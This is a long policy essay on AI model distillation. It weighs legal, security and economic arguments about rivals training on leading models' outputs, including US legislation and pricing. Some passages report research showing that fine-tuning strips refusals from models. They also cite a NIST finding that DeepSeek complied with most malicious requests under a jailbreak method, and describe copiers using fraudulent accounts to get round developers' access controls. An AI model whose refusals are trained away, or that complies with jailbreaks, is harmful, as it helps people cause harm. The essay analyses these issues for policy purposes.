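Developers that screen customers, hide their models' reasoning and ask the US government for help need a better justification than their own profits. They argue that copying breaks a contract, takes their property, produces models without the original's safeguards, and helps China get around US export controls. They also complain that rivals free-ride on their research spending, but that is an argument about incentives rather than rights. Critics reply that the developers built their own models from books, pictures and songs without asking the people who made them.

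### Breaking the terms of service

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI." Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models." Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid customers to develop models that compete with the service. Black Forest Labs lets people use pictures from its image model FLUX.1 dev commercially, but not to "train, fine-tune or distill" a competing model. CNAS notes that the company itself used distillation to make smaller open versions of its premium image generator.

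A company that accepts a clause like these and then trains a competing model on the answers breaks its contract. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. In the market that Qian described, the reseller holds the account with Anthropic, and a Chinese developer that buys the reseller's old records may never have agreed to any terms. Somebody who downloads a public set of images made by GPT-4o hasn't dealt with OpenAI either. The model's developer can sometimes sue an outsider for persuading a customer to break a contract, but it has to show that the outsider knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach.

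American courts have enforced contracts over material that copyright doesn't protect. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a man bought telephone listings on CD-ROM and sold access to them online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The court assumed that copyright didn't cover the listings but still enforced the licence. It reasoned that a licence doesn't create a monopoly, because anyone who got the numbers elsewhere could use them freely.

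In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that Genius was really asserting a copyright in lyrics that belonged to other people. A clause against training a rival looks closer to ProCD's licence, since customers remain free to copy and publish the answers. A court could still decide that the developer had used a contract to give itself the equivalent of a copyright.

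The clause also doesn't make clear which models "compete". A bank's fraud filter trained on GPT's answers doesn't compete with OpenAI, but a general assistant competes with almost everything OpenAI sells, even if a university gives it away. Stanford's researchers took the clause seriously enough to limit Alpaca to academic research.

The best argument against these clauses is that customers can't negotiate them. Since the leading developers all have one, a company building a general-purpose model can't buy training rights to the strongest outputs on ordinary terms. The company loses a shortcut, but it can still enter the market by hiring experts or learning from an open model.

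The contractual objection is therefore sound against customers who accepted the terms, but the remedy may be small. A court usually awards compensation for the loss the breach caused. Anthropic would have to show how many customers it lost because MiniMax trained on 13 million of Anthropic's answers, rather than because of anything else MiniMax did, and nobody outside MiniMax can measure that.

### Taking property

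Words like "theft" suggest that the developer owns a model's answers. Copyright is a weak basis for that claim, because American law protects only works with a human author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that people can own what they contribute to a generated work, such as edits or the arrangement of its parts, but that a prompt alone doesn't normally give them enough control to count as the author. Two months later a federal appeals court upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture for which the applicant had named a machine as the only author.

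The developer's position is weaker still. If anyone contributed something human to an exchange, the customer who wrote the prompt probably did. OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer any rights OpenAI has in the output. A developer with such terms that sued over millions of exchanges would be claiming authorship of text that no person wrote and whose rights it had already assigned to its customers. It also could not claim the fixed damages per work that American law offers owners of registered copyrights, which they can claim without proving a loss.

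Trade-secret law may also support developers' objections. It protects information that is valuable because rivals don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids acquiring such information by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows people to buy a product and work out how it was made.

A developer will find it hard to call finished answers secret when it sells them to millions of people. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, says that outputs aren't trade secrets and that a developer would struggle to prove which of the student model's abilities came from its outputs. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats the trade secret question as new and unsettled. Toner suggests a narrower claim, that a copier may be improperly acquiring the developer's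 training data if distillation lets it recreate that data.

Hidden reasoning traces are more plausibly secrets than finished answers are. Developers withhold them and spend heavily to protect them, and OpenAI's experiment showed that they are valuable. A copier who opened an account under a false name to get them would also be committing misrepresentation.

A 2020 appeals court ruling, Compulife v. Newman, might even help developers who object to the copying of ordinary answers. Anyone could get a free life insurance quote from Compulife's database, but the defendants used a program to collect quotes in bulk. The court held that taking enough of them could amount to misappropriating the database, even though each quote was public. A developer could make the same argument about millions of exchanges with its model. The comparison is imperfect, because the quotes reproduced part of what was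 stored in the database, while a student model doesn't reproduce its teacher's parameters.

The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers access without authorisation. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was entitled to search a database didn't break the Act by searching it for a forbidden purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who opened an account honestly probably doesn't break it by training a rival model on the answers. A company that Anthropic has banned, and that returns under false names, has a much weaker defence. According to CNAS, using fraudulent credentials may violate the Act and may also be wire fraud. Just Security describes the Act as a more direct fit than trade-secret law.

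A strong case is of limited use if the defendants are in China. Maldonado expects prosecutions of people there to be mostly unenforceable, even when investigators can identify them. Resellers may be easier to reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers had used the service to make fake sexual images. According to CNAS, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

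The law might therefore mainly protect a model's hidden reasoning and locked accounts. A copier that pays for finished answers under its own name has broken a contract, but it is hard to say what property it has taken.

### Losing the safeguards

Just Security and Maldonado both warn that a copy can keep the teacher's dangerous abilities without the training that makes the teacher refuse dangerous requests. Someone could then use the copy to help with cyberattacks or weapons. Just Security attributes the warning to "academic and industry research" but doesn't name a test.

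There is good evidence that dangerous abilities can transfer. In OpenAI's experiment, the student model trained on the full reasoning was better at exploiting weaknesses in software.

The evidence about refusals is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues' copies of ChatGPT learned its refusals. But in 2023, Qi and colleagues took models that refused most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, including the Alpaca examples that Stanford had bought from OpenAI. The models then complied with harmful requests noticeably more often. Examples written by people had a similar effect, so the damage seems to come from fine-tuning on harmless tasks, regardless of who wrote the answers.

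Chinese models do badly on some safety tests. In September 2025, NIST's centre for AI standards reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. This doesn't establish that distillation caused the difference. DeepSeek may have put less effort into refusals, in which case a model trained entirely on its own data would have had the same problem.

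A fair test of whether copying itself removes safeguards would compare a student trained on a teacher's answers with one trained on answers to the same tasks from another source. Until someone does this for a large commercial campaign, the claim is mostly an inference, though a reasonable one, because copiers usually remove refusals from their training sets and a company in a hurry may not replace them.

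However, a copier could keep the refusals or buy more at very little cost. Some safeguards can't pass to a copy because they are outside the model. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on its own computers to check requests and answers. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave such checks out, including when the model was published by an American developer.

The American government doesn't always want the safeguards either. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, quotes a Defense Department strategy that calls for models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". She also cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military requests, which gives the department a reason to train the refusals out of models. It could do so with permission, on models it had licensed, but the resulting models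 would still lack those refusals.

The objection is really to releasing capable models without adequate safeguards, so it applies equally to a careless company that copies and one that trains everything itself. Copying matters here if it lets a careless company reach a dangerous ability sooner.

### Undermining export controls

CNAS argues that copiers weaken American controls on chip exports to China by having American data centres generate their training data. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls this a loophole.

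US export rules treat renting chips and buying a model's answers differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. In June, CNAS reported that the department didn't count answers bought through an API as a controlled item.

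But copiers obtain little computing this way. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses, and training on a token takes about six. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token (an assumption, since developers keep the number private), then generating 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for Moonshot and MiniMax, takes about 8 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens using 37 billion parameters for each, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 40 times as many. If copying seriously weakens the controls, it must be because the teacher's answers are better than any the copier could have generated with the same chips.

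The first sign of what happens when access gets harder came in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

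That supports CNAS's view that copying is useful to these companies, but it comes from a single anonymous source, who named the safeguards as only one of the causes. On 23 November, Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size, and said it performed as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot, by contrast, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. That delay would come from reduced access to chips rather than from limits on copying.

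The argument also assumes that the copied abilities reach the Chinese state, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Just Security cites dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a company on one such system. But neither source shows how much worse those systems would be without the outputs of American models, and the military could use any open model that was good enough, including an American one.

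Copying probably helps the Chinese military mainly by saving it time, and CNAS thinks a few months could matter a great deal now that models have begun to help develop their successors. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants the United States to use a longer lead to make its own models safer. Both are sensible reasons to want that lead, though they depend on American developers using the time that way.

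American policy has not given that lead the same weight everywhere. Just Security notes that in January 2026 the government relaxed its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Toner also warns against focusing on distillation while neglecting other leaks. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in early 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. One stolen message might help a rival as much as a large collection of answers, because a research method can fit into a single sentence.

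National security gives the government a reason to act even if the developers have no property right in their outputs. But that reason applies only to copying that helps a hostile state, and not to a Canadian start-up or an American university that trains on the same outputs.

### The charge of inconsistency

American developers trained their models on enormous collections of books, articles, pictures and recordings, mostly without permission. They defend this as fair use, an exception in American copyright law for some unlicensed copying. They argue that a model learns patterns and facts from a work without taking the author's expression, much as a person learns to write by reading. A student model also learns patterns from its teacher's outputs, so the developers seem to have no complaint about it unless learning from somebody's work is unfair, in which case they owe a great many authors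 money. Elon Musk made a short version of this charge in February, when he called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", although his own company had trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs.

The developers' simplest reply is that copiers agreed to a contract and developers did not. They can consistently say that copyright allows learning and that people should keep their promises. Yet many websites also had terms against automated collection, and Just Security, which supports sanctions, accepts that developers may have violated some of them. A developer could answer that its programs never clicked "I agree", whereas a customer with an account did. That is a real legal difference, but it is a weak moral defense for a company that knew what the websites' owners wanted.

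Another reply is that the copiers used false accounts, but the developers' own record makes this awkward to argue. In June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative", but that fair use didn't excuse Anthropic's building of a permanent library from more than 7 million pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

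The ruling suggests a principle that the developers could apply to everyone. Training on lawfully acquired material would be acceptable, but acquiring material by piracy or fraud would not. By that principle, MiniMax was wrong to use false accounts, and Anthropic was wrong to download pirated books. But training on answers that customers had freely posted would not be wrong, so developers would have to stop describing all unauthorised distillation as theft.

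One point in the copiers' favour is that they or their resellers generally paid something for Claude's answers, whereas the authors in the Bartz case got nothing until they sued.

The third reply is that a student model replaces its teacher, while a chatbot doesn't replace a novel. American courts do consider this when deciding whether a use is fair. They look at the use's effect on the original's market, as well as its purpose, the nature of the original work and the amount taken.

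Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the closest case to distillation. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points in court decisions. It refused to license its material to Ross Intelligence, which wanted to build a competing search tool. Ross then bought training data that another company had prepared using Westlaw's summaries. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence, mainly because Ross had used the summaries to build a substitute for Westlaw. He also counted possible harm to a market in AI training data. The ruling concerned a search tool rather than a generative model, and an appeals court agreed to review it.

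The Westlaw case resembles the copying that developers object to, since it involves a rival, a refusal to license, an intermediary and a competing product. But Westlaw's summaries can have copyright because human editors wrote them, while most of Claude's answers probably can't. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so someone who trains a model on answers that have no copyright doesn't need it. The ruling supports the developers' moral objection to copying that produces a substitute, but it doesn't give them a legal right to enforce.

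The reply about substitution also fails when a model competes with the people whose work it learned from. A listener can play a generated pop song instead of a recorded one, and a magazine can buy a generated picture instead of paying an illustrator. Illustrators sued Stability AI and Midjourney in 2023, and in June 2024 the three largest record companies sued Suno and Udio, which sell generated songs, over training on the companies' recordings. The record companies later accused Suno of bypassing YouTube's protection against downloading, an accusation that resembles the developers' own complaint about false accounts. Universal and Warner settled with Udio in late 2025, and Warner also settled with Suno. The deals included licences, so at least some music developers decided to pay.

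Judges have disagreed about this kind of competition. In Kadrey v. Meta, two days after the Anthropic ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. But he thought training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had compared that worry to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing books. A developer that agrees with Alsup about novelists will struggle to explain why competition from a student model is so much worse.

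A developer can point to the degree of similarity. A copier tries to reproduce one product's performance and sell it to the same customers, while a general text model learns a little from each of millions of authors. This distinction is fair for most novelists, but much less convincing for a musician or an illustrator whose style a customer can ask for by name.

The charge of inconsistency therefore weakens the property argument most. Developers can still complain of fraud if they are willing to accept the same rule themselves, and the charge has little bearing on the national security argument, which, according to Just Security, doesn't depend on the developers' "commercial innocence".

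### The law in December 2026

The main statement of American policy is NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent to government departments on 23 April 2026. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract American models' abilities. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the measures promised in the memorandum, none of which is a penalty: sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing good defensive practice and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable.

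The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign organisations have extracted the abilities of closed American models. The State Department would publish a list of these organisations, and the president could freeze their American assets. A committee would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it.

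The bill then stalled, at least in public. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, but on 15 November Hansen was still urging the government to pass it. Meanwhile, two House members drew up a milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

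US officials have made threats but taken little action. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built models on "theft", and said the government was finding American watermarks in many of those models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the list over distillation.

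| 2026 | Measure | Effect on copiers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Committee approves H.R. 8283 | None unless it becomes law |
| 23 April | NSTM-4 | Help for developers, no penalties |
| June | Panel approves listing DeepSeek | Administration holds off |
| 21 July | Treasury threatens sanctions | None imposed by mid-October |
| October | AI Cyber Defense Act proposed | Voluntary standards if it becomes law |
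| 19 November | Licences for remote use of chips | Less computing power, no rule on distillation |

Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from copying. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for its work on military AI, and the September advisory still accused it of distillation. API answers didn't count as a controlled item in June, so CNAS warned that American companies might be able to keep answering a listed company's requests. It recommended an executive order that would ban such services directly. In a Chinese commentary on NSTM-4, Fudan University reads the American measures as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

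### Research and open models

H.R. 8283 shows how a rule against industrial copying could cover much smaller projects. As introduced, the bill applies to unauthorised extraction to train another model in any of three cases: the copier evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. It also lets officials infer the copier's purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of requests or their concentration on one skill.

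Suppose a doctoral student in Munich buys 10,000 answers from Claude with her own credit card and publishes a small general assistant trained on them. If her model counts as a competitor under Anthropic's terms, she has met the bill's definition of extraction without deceiving anyone. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out such an extraction, wherever that person lives, so she could be named on a public list alongside DeepSeek. An American student who did the same could not be listed, and neither could xAI for training Grok on OpenAI's outputs.

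The government probably wouldn't pursue her, but a university's lawyers might not want to rely on that. Maldonado proposes limiting the definition to systematic extraction through deliberate account fraud, and explicitly protecting academic research, security testing and open-source development. She objects that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because private companies write them and change them often. Fedasiuk (2026) takes much the same position in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He would punish industrial-scale fraud but not ban distillation, because a ban would be unenforceable and would mainly protect two or three leading developers.

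Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, since most of that evidence would come from the developers themselves. The September advisory is a good argument for her proposal, because it apparently named GPT-5 as a teacher of a model released months before GPT-5.

Sanctions could also hurt American users of Chinese open models. Just Security warns that full sanctions would raise difficult questions for companies that have built products on these models, and that American cloud providers would have to check their customers more closely. If the US government sanctioned Moonshot, for example, Thinking Machines would have to work out whether it could legally keep using Kimi K2.5, which it had already downloaded for free.

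## Does copying weaken the incentive to build new models?

Developers also object to copying on economic grounds, and this objection would hold even if copying broke no contract or law. Building a model costs a great deal, and if rivals can copy it cheaply, its developer may not earn the money back and may spend less on the next one. Economists call such copying free-riding because the rival benefits from the developer's investment without sharing its cost.

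### The builder's sums

According to *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article, the initial training of a new Claude model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Several more months of training follow, partly with paid experts. This money is sunk, so the developer can't recover it by selling less or closing the service. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the model, nothing is left to pay for the training.

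Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, stated the problem in a form that economists still use. Information is expensive to discover but cheap to pass on. Once someone has discovered it, society does best if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of sending it. But an inventor paid only that price earns nothing for inventing, so a free market will produce too few inventions.

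Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a model that customers will use for a year. The model earns $100 million a month above its running costs until a cheap rival matches it, and $20 million a month after that. These figures are invented, but the four and seven months in the table are Epoch AI's average lags for open-weight models behind closed ones and Chinese models behind American ones, respectively.

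| When a cheap rival matches the model | Earned over the year | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1,200 million | $600 million profit |
| After 7 months | $800 million | $200 million profit |
| After 4 months | $560 million | $40 million loss |

The developer needs a lead of four and a half months to break even. If it expects a shorter one, it will build a cheaper model or none at all.

Arrow also gave a reason why competition can encourage invention. When a monopolist invents something better, the new profits partly replace those it was already earning, while a company that earns little from its existing product has less to lose. A developer whose model faces cheap copies after four months therefore has a good reason to develop a successor quickly, as long as the successor can earn back its cost.

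### Imitation in other industries

In 1981 Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first measurements of imitation costs. They collected figures from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies on 48 new products, as Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating companies estimated the figures for the other 14. On average, imitating a product legally cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long.

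The relative cost of imitation varied a lot between products. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about one in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked.

Text models look far cheaper to imitate than that. MiniMax's estimated token bill of $2.0 million to $4.9 million is less than 2% of a $300 million training run. But the token bill is only a small part of what a copier spends, while Mansfield and his colleagues counted all of an imitator's spending before launch, including research, factories and marketing.

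Epoch AI's rough guess that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold is a better basis for comparison. If the cut is fourfold and computing is the only cost, copying costs 25% as much as building. If computing is instead two thirds of the builder's costs and the copier saves nothing on the rest, copying costs 50% as much. Either way, distillation would be cheaper than the average imitation in the 1981 sample, but not far outside the sample's range. The copy may also be worse than the original.

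The companies in the sample developed new products even though rivals imitated 60% of their successful patented ones within four years. Mansfield thinks they did so mostly because they expected to make a profit anyway. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%. The figure for drugs was about 30%, because without a patent a rival could often work out what was in a new drug and start making it quickly and cheaply.

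A text model resembles a drug in this respect, because a rival can learn a lot from the finished product. Its developer also has much less time before imitators catch up than most of those companies had, since free models catch up in four months rather than four years.

### Cheaper access now, fewer models later

Once a model exists, a high price keeps out people who could use it at little cost to anyone. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 to generate and sell for $10. A school that values them at $5 won't buy them, so the school and the seller together lose $4 of possible gain. A cheap copy would let the school buy the tokens, but it may also mean that nobody builds the next model.

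In the $600 million example, suppose copying shortens the developer's lead from seven months to four. The developer earns $240 million less. Most of that goes to its customers as lower prices, which is neither a gain nor a loss for society overall. Society gains because people who couldn't afford the model before can now use it. If their use is worth $20 million a month after running costs, three extra months are worth $60 million.

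Now suppose the model is worth $2 billion to society after all its costs. Copying then does more good than harm only if it stops fewer than about 3% of such models from being built. That percentage is only as reliable as the invented figures used to calculate it, and a developer that expects a loss may delay a model or make it smaller instead of cancelling it, in which case society would lose much less. Even so, the harm from losing a few models could easily exceed the benefit of a lot of cheap access.

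Innovators rarely capture all the benefit of their work, even without distillation. In a study of 17 industrial innovations, Mansfield and his colleagues found a median rate of return of 56% for society and 25% for the investing company. Many economists take such gaps to mean that companies invest too little in new technology, and by that reasoning copying makes an existing shortage worse. However, the companies in the study still received a large enough share to invest, even though much of the benefit went to others.

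Copying also helps people build new models. A rule that protected leading developers' income by restricting copying would raise costs for smaller developers, some of which might otherwise have built something new. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* urges caution about policies that target distillation.

### Prices and investment in 2026

Free-riding does not yet seem to have discouraged investors from funding the leading developers, though nearly two years have passed since DeepSeek released R1, a strong and cheap model that OpenAI believes was distilled from its own. OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). By July, investors valued each company at nearly $1 trillion.

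The figures show that spending on new models has not collapsed so far. Investment might have been even higher without copying, and investors may be wrong about future profits. Axios reports that American companies' sudden enthusiasm for open models has made easy returns look less certain.

Prices for top models have also held up fairly well. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $60 per million output tokens, and in late 2026 it charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Since newer models often write long reasoning before they answer, the price of an answer may well have risen. Anthropic also charges $50 for Claude Fable 5, about 12 times what Meta charges for Muse Spark.

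Older abilities have become far cheaper, but customers have responded by using models much more. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* cites an estimate that token use grew roughly 17,000-fold in four years. Even if the average price had fallen 600-fold, the drop reported for this market, spending on tokens would have grown about 28-fold. The usage and price figures come from different studies and may not cover the same years, so the 28-fold figure is only a rough estimate.

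Developers just below the top are under more pressure. In June and July 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba each introduced a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Fedasiuk wrote in August that Chinese open models now handled most of the world's AI work, although nobody can count everything people run on their own computers. A company whose best model is only as good as these has to compete with models its customers can download.

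If free-riding is reducing investment anywhere, it is probably in these companies. The loss would be hard to detect, because a start-up that never raised money leaves no record of the model it would have built. But investors still back some of these companies. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American company that plans open models, was worth $25 billion before it had released one. The article also notes that developers of closed models can charge for every query, while developers of open models have a harder time making money.

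### Distillation and ordinary competition

Much of the pressure on prices would exist without distillation. Meta has its own chips and researchers, and it deliberately undercut its rivals. A company can also learn from a rival's published research without prompting the rival's model.

Chinese developers have also made their own advances. Fedasiuk treats Moonshot's method for having many agents work together as home-grown, and expects that preventing unauthorised distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Sequoia Capital agrees that distillation doesn't explain all of China's lead in open models, but argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the best.

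Copying costs a developer only the extra earnings from the months that distillation takes off its lead. In the earlier example, if an independent rival would have caught up after seven months and distillation cuts that to four, copying costs the developer $240 million. Its earnings would have been lower in the last five months even without copying. If the independent rival would have needed only five months, the loss from copying is $80 million.

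Anthropic's new safeguards, which it says have sharply reduced copying, may have provided a way to measure this difference. If distillation was the main reason for Chinese developers' progress, they should fall further behind over the next year and put less pressure on the prices of the best American models.

But copiers may have switched to a different developer's model. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers are now rushing to distil Google's latest models. An unchanged gap could therefore mean either that distillation never mattered much or that Gemini is a good enough substitute. Such switching also means that one developer's spending on safeguards can increase the copying of another developer's model.

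### Selling the right to distil

A developer that can't prevent copying might do better to charge for it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that many buyers of the right to distil a model could together cover its cost. He has also argued that these buyers stay behind the leader because they depend on it for their next improvement.

The earlier example of a text copier gives an idea of what buyers might pay for a licence. A copy would bring the copier $46.7 million after the cost of exchanges. With permission, it would run no risk of being caught, so its only other cost would be the $20 million of fixed costs, and it could pay up to $26.7 million for a licence. At that price, the builder of the $600 million model would need 23 such buyers to recover its cost.

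That works only if the buyers sell to different customers. If two of them share one market, each copy brings in $22.2 million before fixed costs, and neither buyer could pay more than $2.2 million. So a developer could recover its costs by licensing a bank, a hospital group and a car maker, but it could hardly do so by licensing 23 companies that all want to sell a general assistant.

Sequoia Capital proposes that leading developers sell metered and audited training rights to approved companies in Western and allied countries. The rights would cover only particular abilities, would not extend to the newest model, and would exclude the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity skills. If no such market develops, the government could make access a condition of large federal AI contracts.

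The lag would have to be short, because a company made to wait six months could often learn from a free model instead. It would pay only for abilities in which the free models had not caught up.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants smaller American developers to be able to train open models on the leading models' outputs, using ordinary accounts instead of stolen ones. When CNBC asked him about Chinese distillation in September, he answered "I would do nothing" and said there was a case for an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

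Tan argues that developers overreach when they dictate what customers may do with models' answers, and like the other critics, he thinks they are being inconsistent. He most fears a single company getting ahead of everyone else. But he wants the best models to keep a price premium large enough to sustain their developers, and he calls the balance "a tightrope". 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026), a Taiwanese report, adds that he thinks developers should protect their lead through pricing rather than regulation.

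He has an interest in the outcome. Of the 196 start-ups at Y Combinator's latest presentation day, 149 worked on AI or machine learning, and many of them would benefit from cheaper models. He may still be right, but he doesn't explain how a developer could keep charging a premium while selling training data to its competitors at the ordinary price. At 30 cents an exchange, the text copier pays the developer $2.7 million for outputs that bring in over $49 million.

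Resale makes the problem worse, because others can train on the licensed copy's answers without paying the original developer. A contract could require the buyer to prevent this, but the buyer would have less money than OpenAI to spend on detection, and less reason to try. If the buyer publishes its model's parameters, as Tan would like, others can use the model without buying a licence.

The seller also loses control over safeguards. It could insist on testing each copy before release, but the buyer or its customers could later weaken the copy's refusals by fine-tuning it again. Leaving exchanges on dangerous subjects out of the training data, as Sequoia Capital suggests, is more reliable because the copy is never trained on them.

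Casado's point about second place is right if buyers only imitate the seller's model. But a buyer can go on to train its own model with reinforcement learning, or learn from several teachers with different strengths, and a company with enough chips might then overtake the seller. The buyers who could pay the most would therefore be the greatest threat to developers. Developers would be safest selling to a rich company that wants the model for a different business.

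### What developers already sell

Google has found such a customer in Apple. In January 2026, the two companies confirmed a multiyear deal for Google's technology to support Apple's models, including those behind the voice assistant Siri. They didn't disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) reports that Apple had earlier planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

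MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres. Apple can have Gemini perform tasks and explain its reasoning, then use the results to train smaller models that run on Apple's devices. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* says that Apple is paying for what Chinese companies allegedly do in secret.

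A payment of $1 billion a year could cover the initial training of a leading model, which supports Casado's claim that buyers can repay a developer's costs. But Apple is buying much more than the right to distil, and few companies could pay as much. Apple also makes its money mainly from devices, so Google has little reason to fear that Apple will sell other businesses a cheaper version of Gemini.

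Google offers ordinary companies something more limited. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* describes an early version of the service, open to approved customers for an initial 30 days. The customer supplies up to 50,000 prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answers each up to five times. Google then trains a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the answers and the "raw thoughts" behind them.

That gives the student at most 250,000 answers, less than a third of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. It should be plenty for a single narrow task, since Google Cloud expects a noticeable improvement from about 1,000 examples.

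The student model runs on Google's computers, and the customer pays to use it there. This avoids most of the objections to selling distillation, because Google can keep its own checks in place and the customer never receives the parameters, so can't publish them. It also makes the service useless to a company that wants an independent model. OpenAI's distillation tool works the same way, so we can't learn from either product whether a developer could profitably sell training rights to a rival.

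### Different terms for different customers

A developer that knew what each customer wanted could charge a bank one price and a copier another. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) studies a developer that doesn't know this, and so offers a menu of plans and learns something about customers from the ones they choose. The paper uses this to explain why developers' prices vary with how much customers use a model and how far they customise it.

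The revised version of *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* finds that the best plans are commitments to spend. The customer pays in advance for a budget and divides it among different kinds of tokens, which the developer prices at running cost. Customers who gain more from the model choose larger budgets, and the developer makes its profit on the budget instead of on each token.

A copier undermines this because it can pose as any other customer. Suppose an exchange costs 5 cents to run and the ordinary price is 30 cents. The developer adds a plan for heavy users, with a fixed fee and then 5 cents per exchange. On the new plan, the text copier would buy 12.4 million exchanges instead of 8.85 million. Switching would be worth about $2.5 million to the copier, so it would stay on the ordinary plan if the fee were any higher. The developer's profit from the copier therefore rises only from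 $2.2 million to $2.5 million, while the copier still makes over $46 million before its fixed costs.

To charge more for training on its outputs, the developer has to sell something that copiers want much more than other customers do. Full reasoning traces nearly fit that description. The developer could keep selling answers with a summary of the reasoning at the ordinary price, and sell full traces with permission to train on them under a separate licence. Apple's deal and Google's distillation service both include the reasoning.

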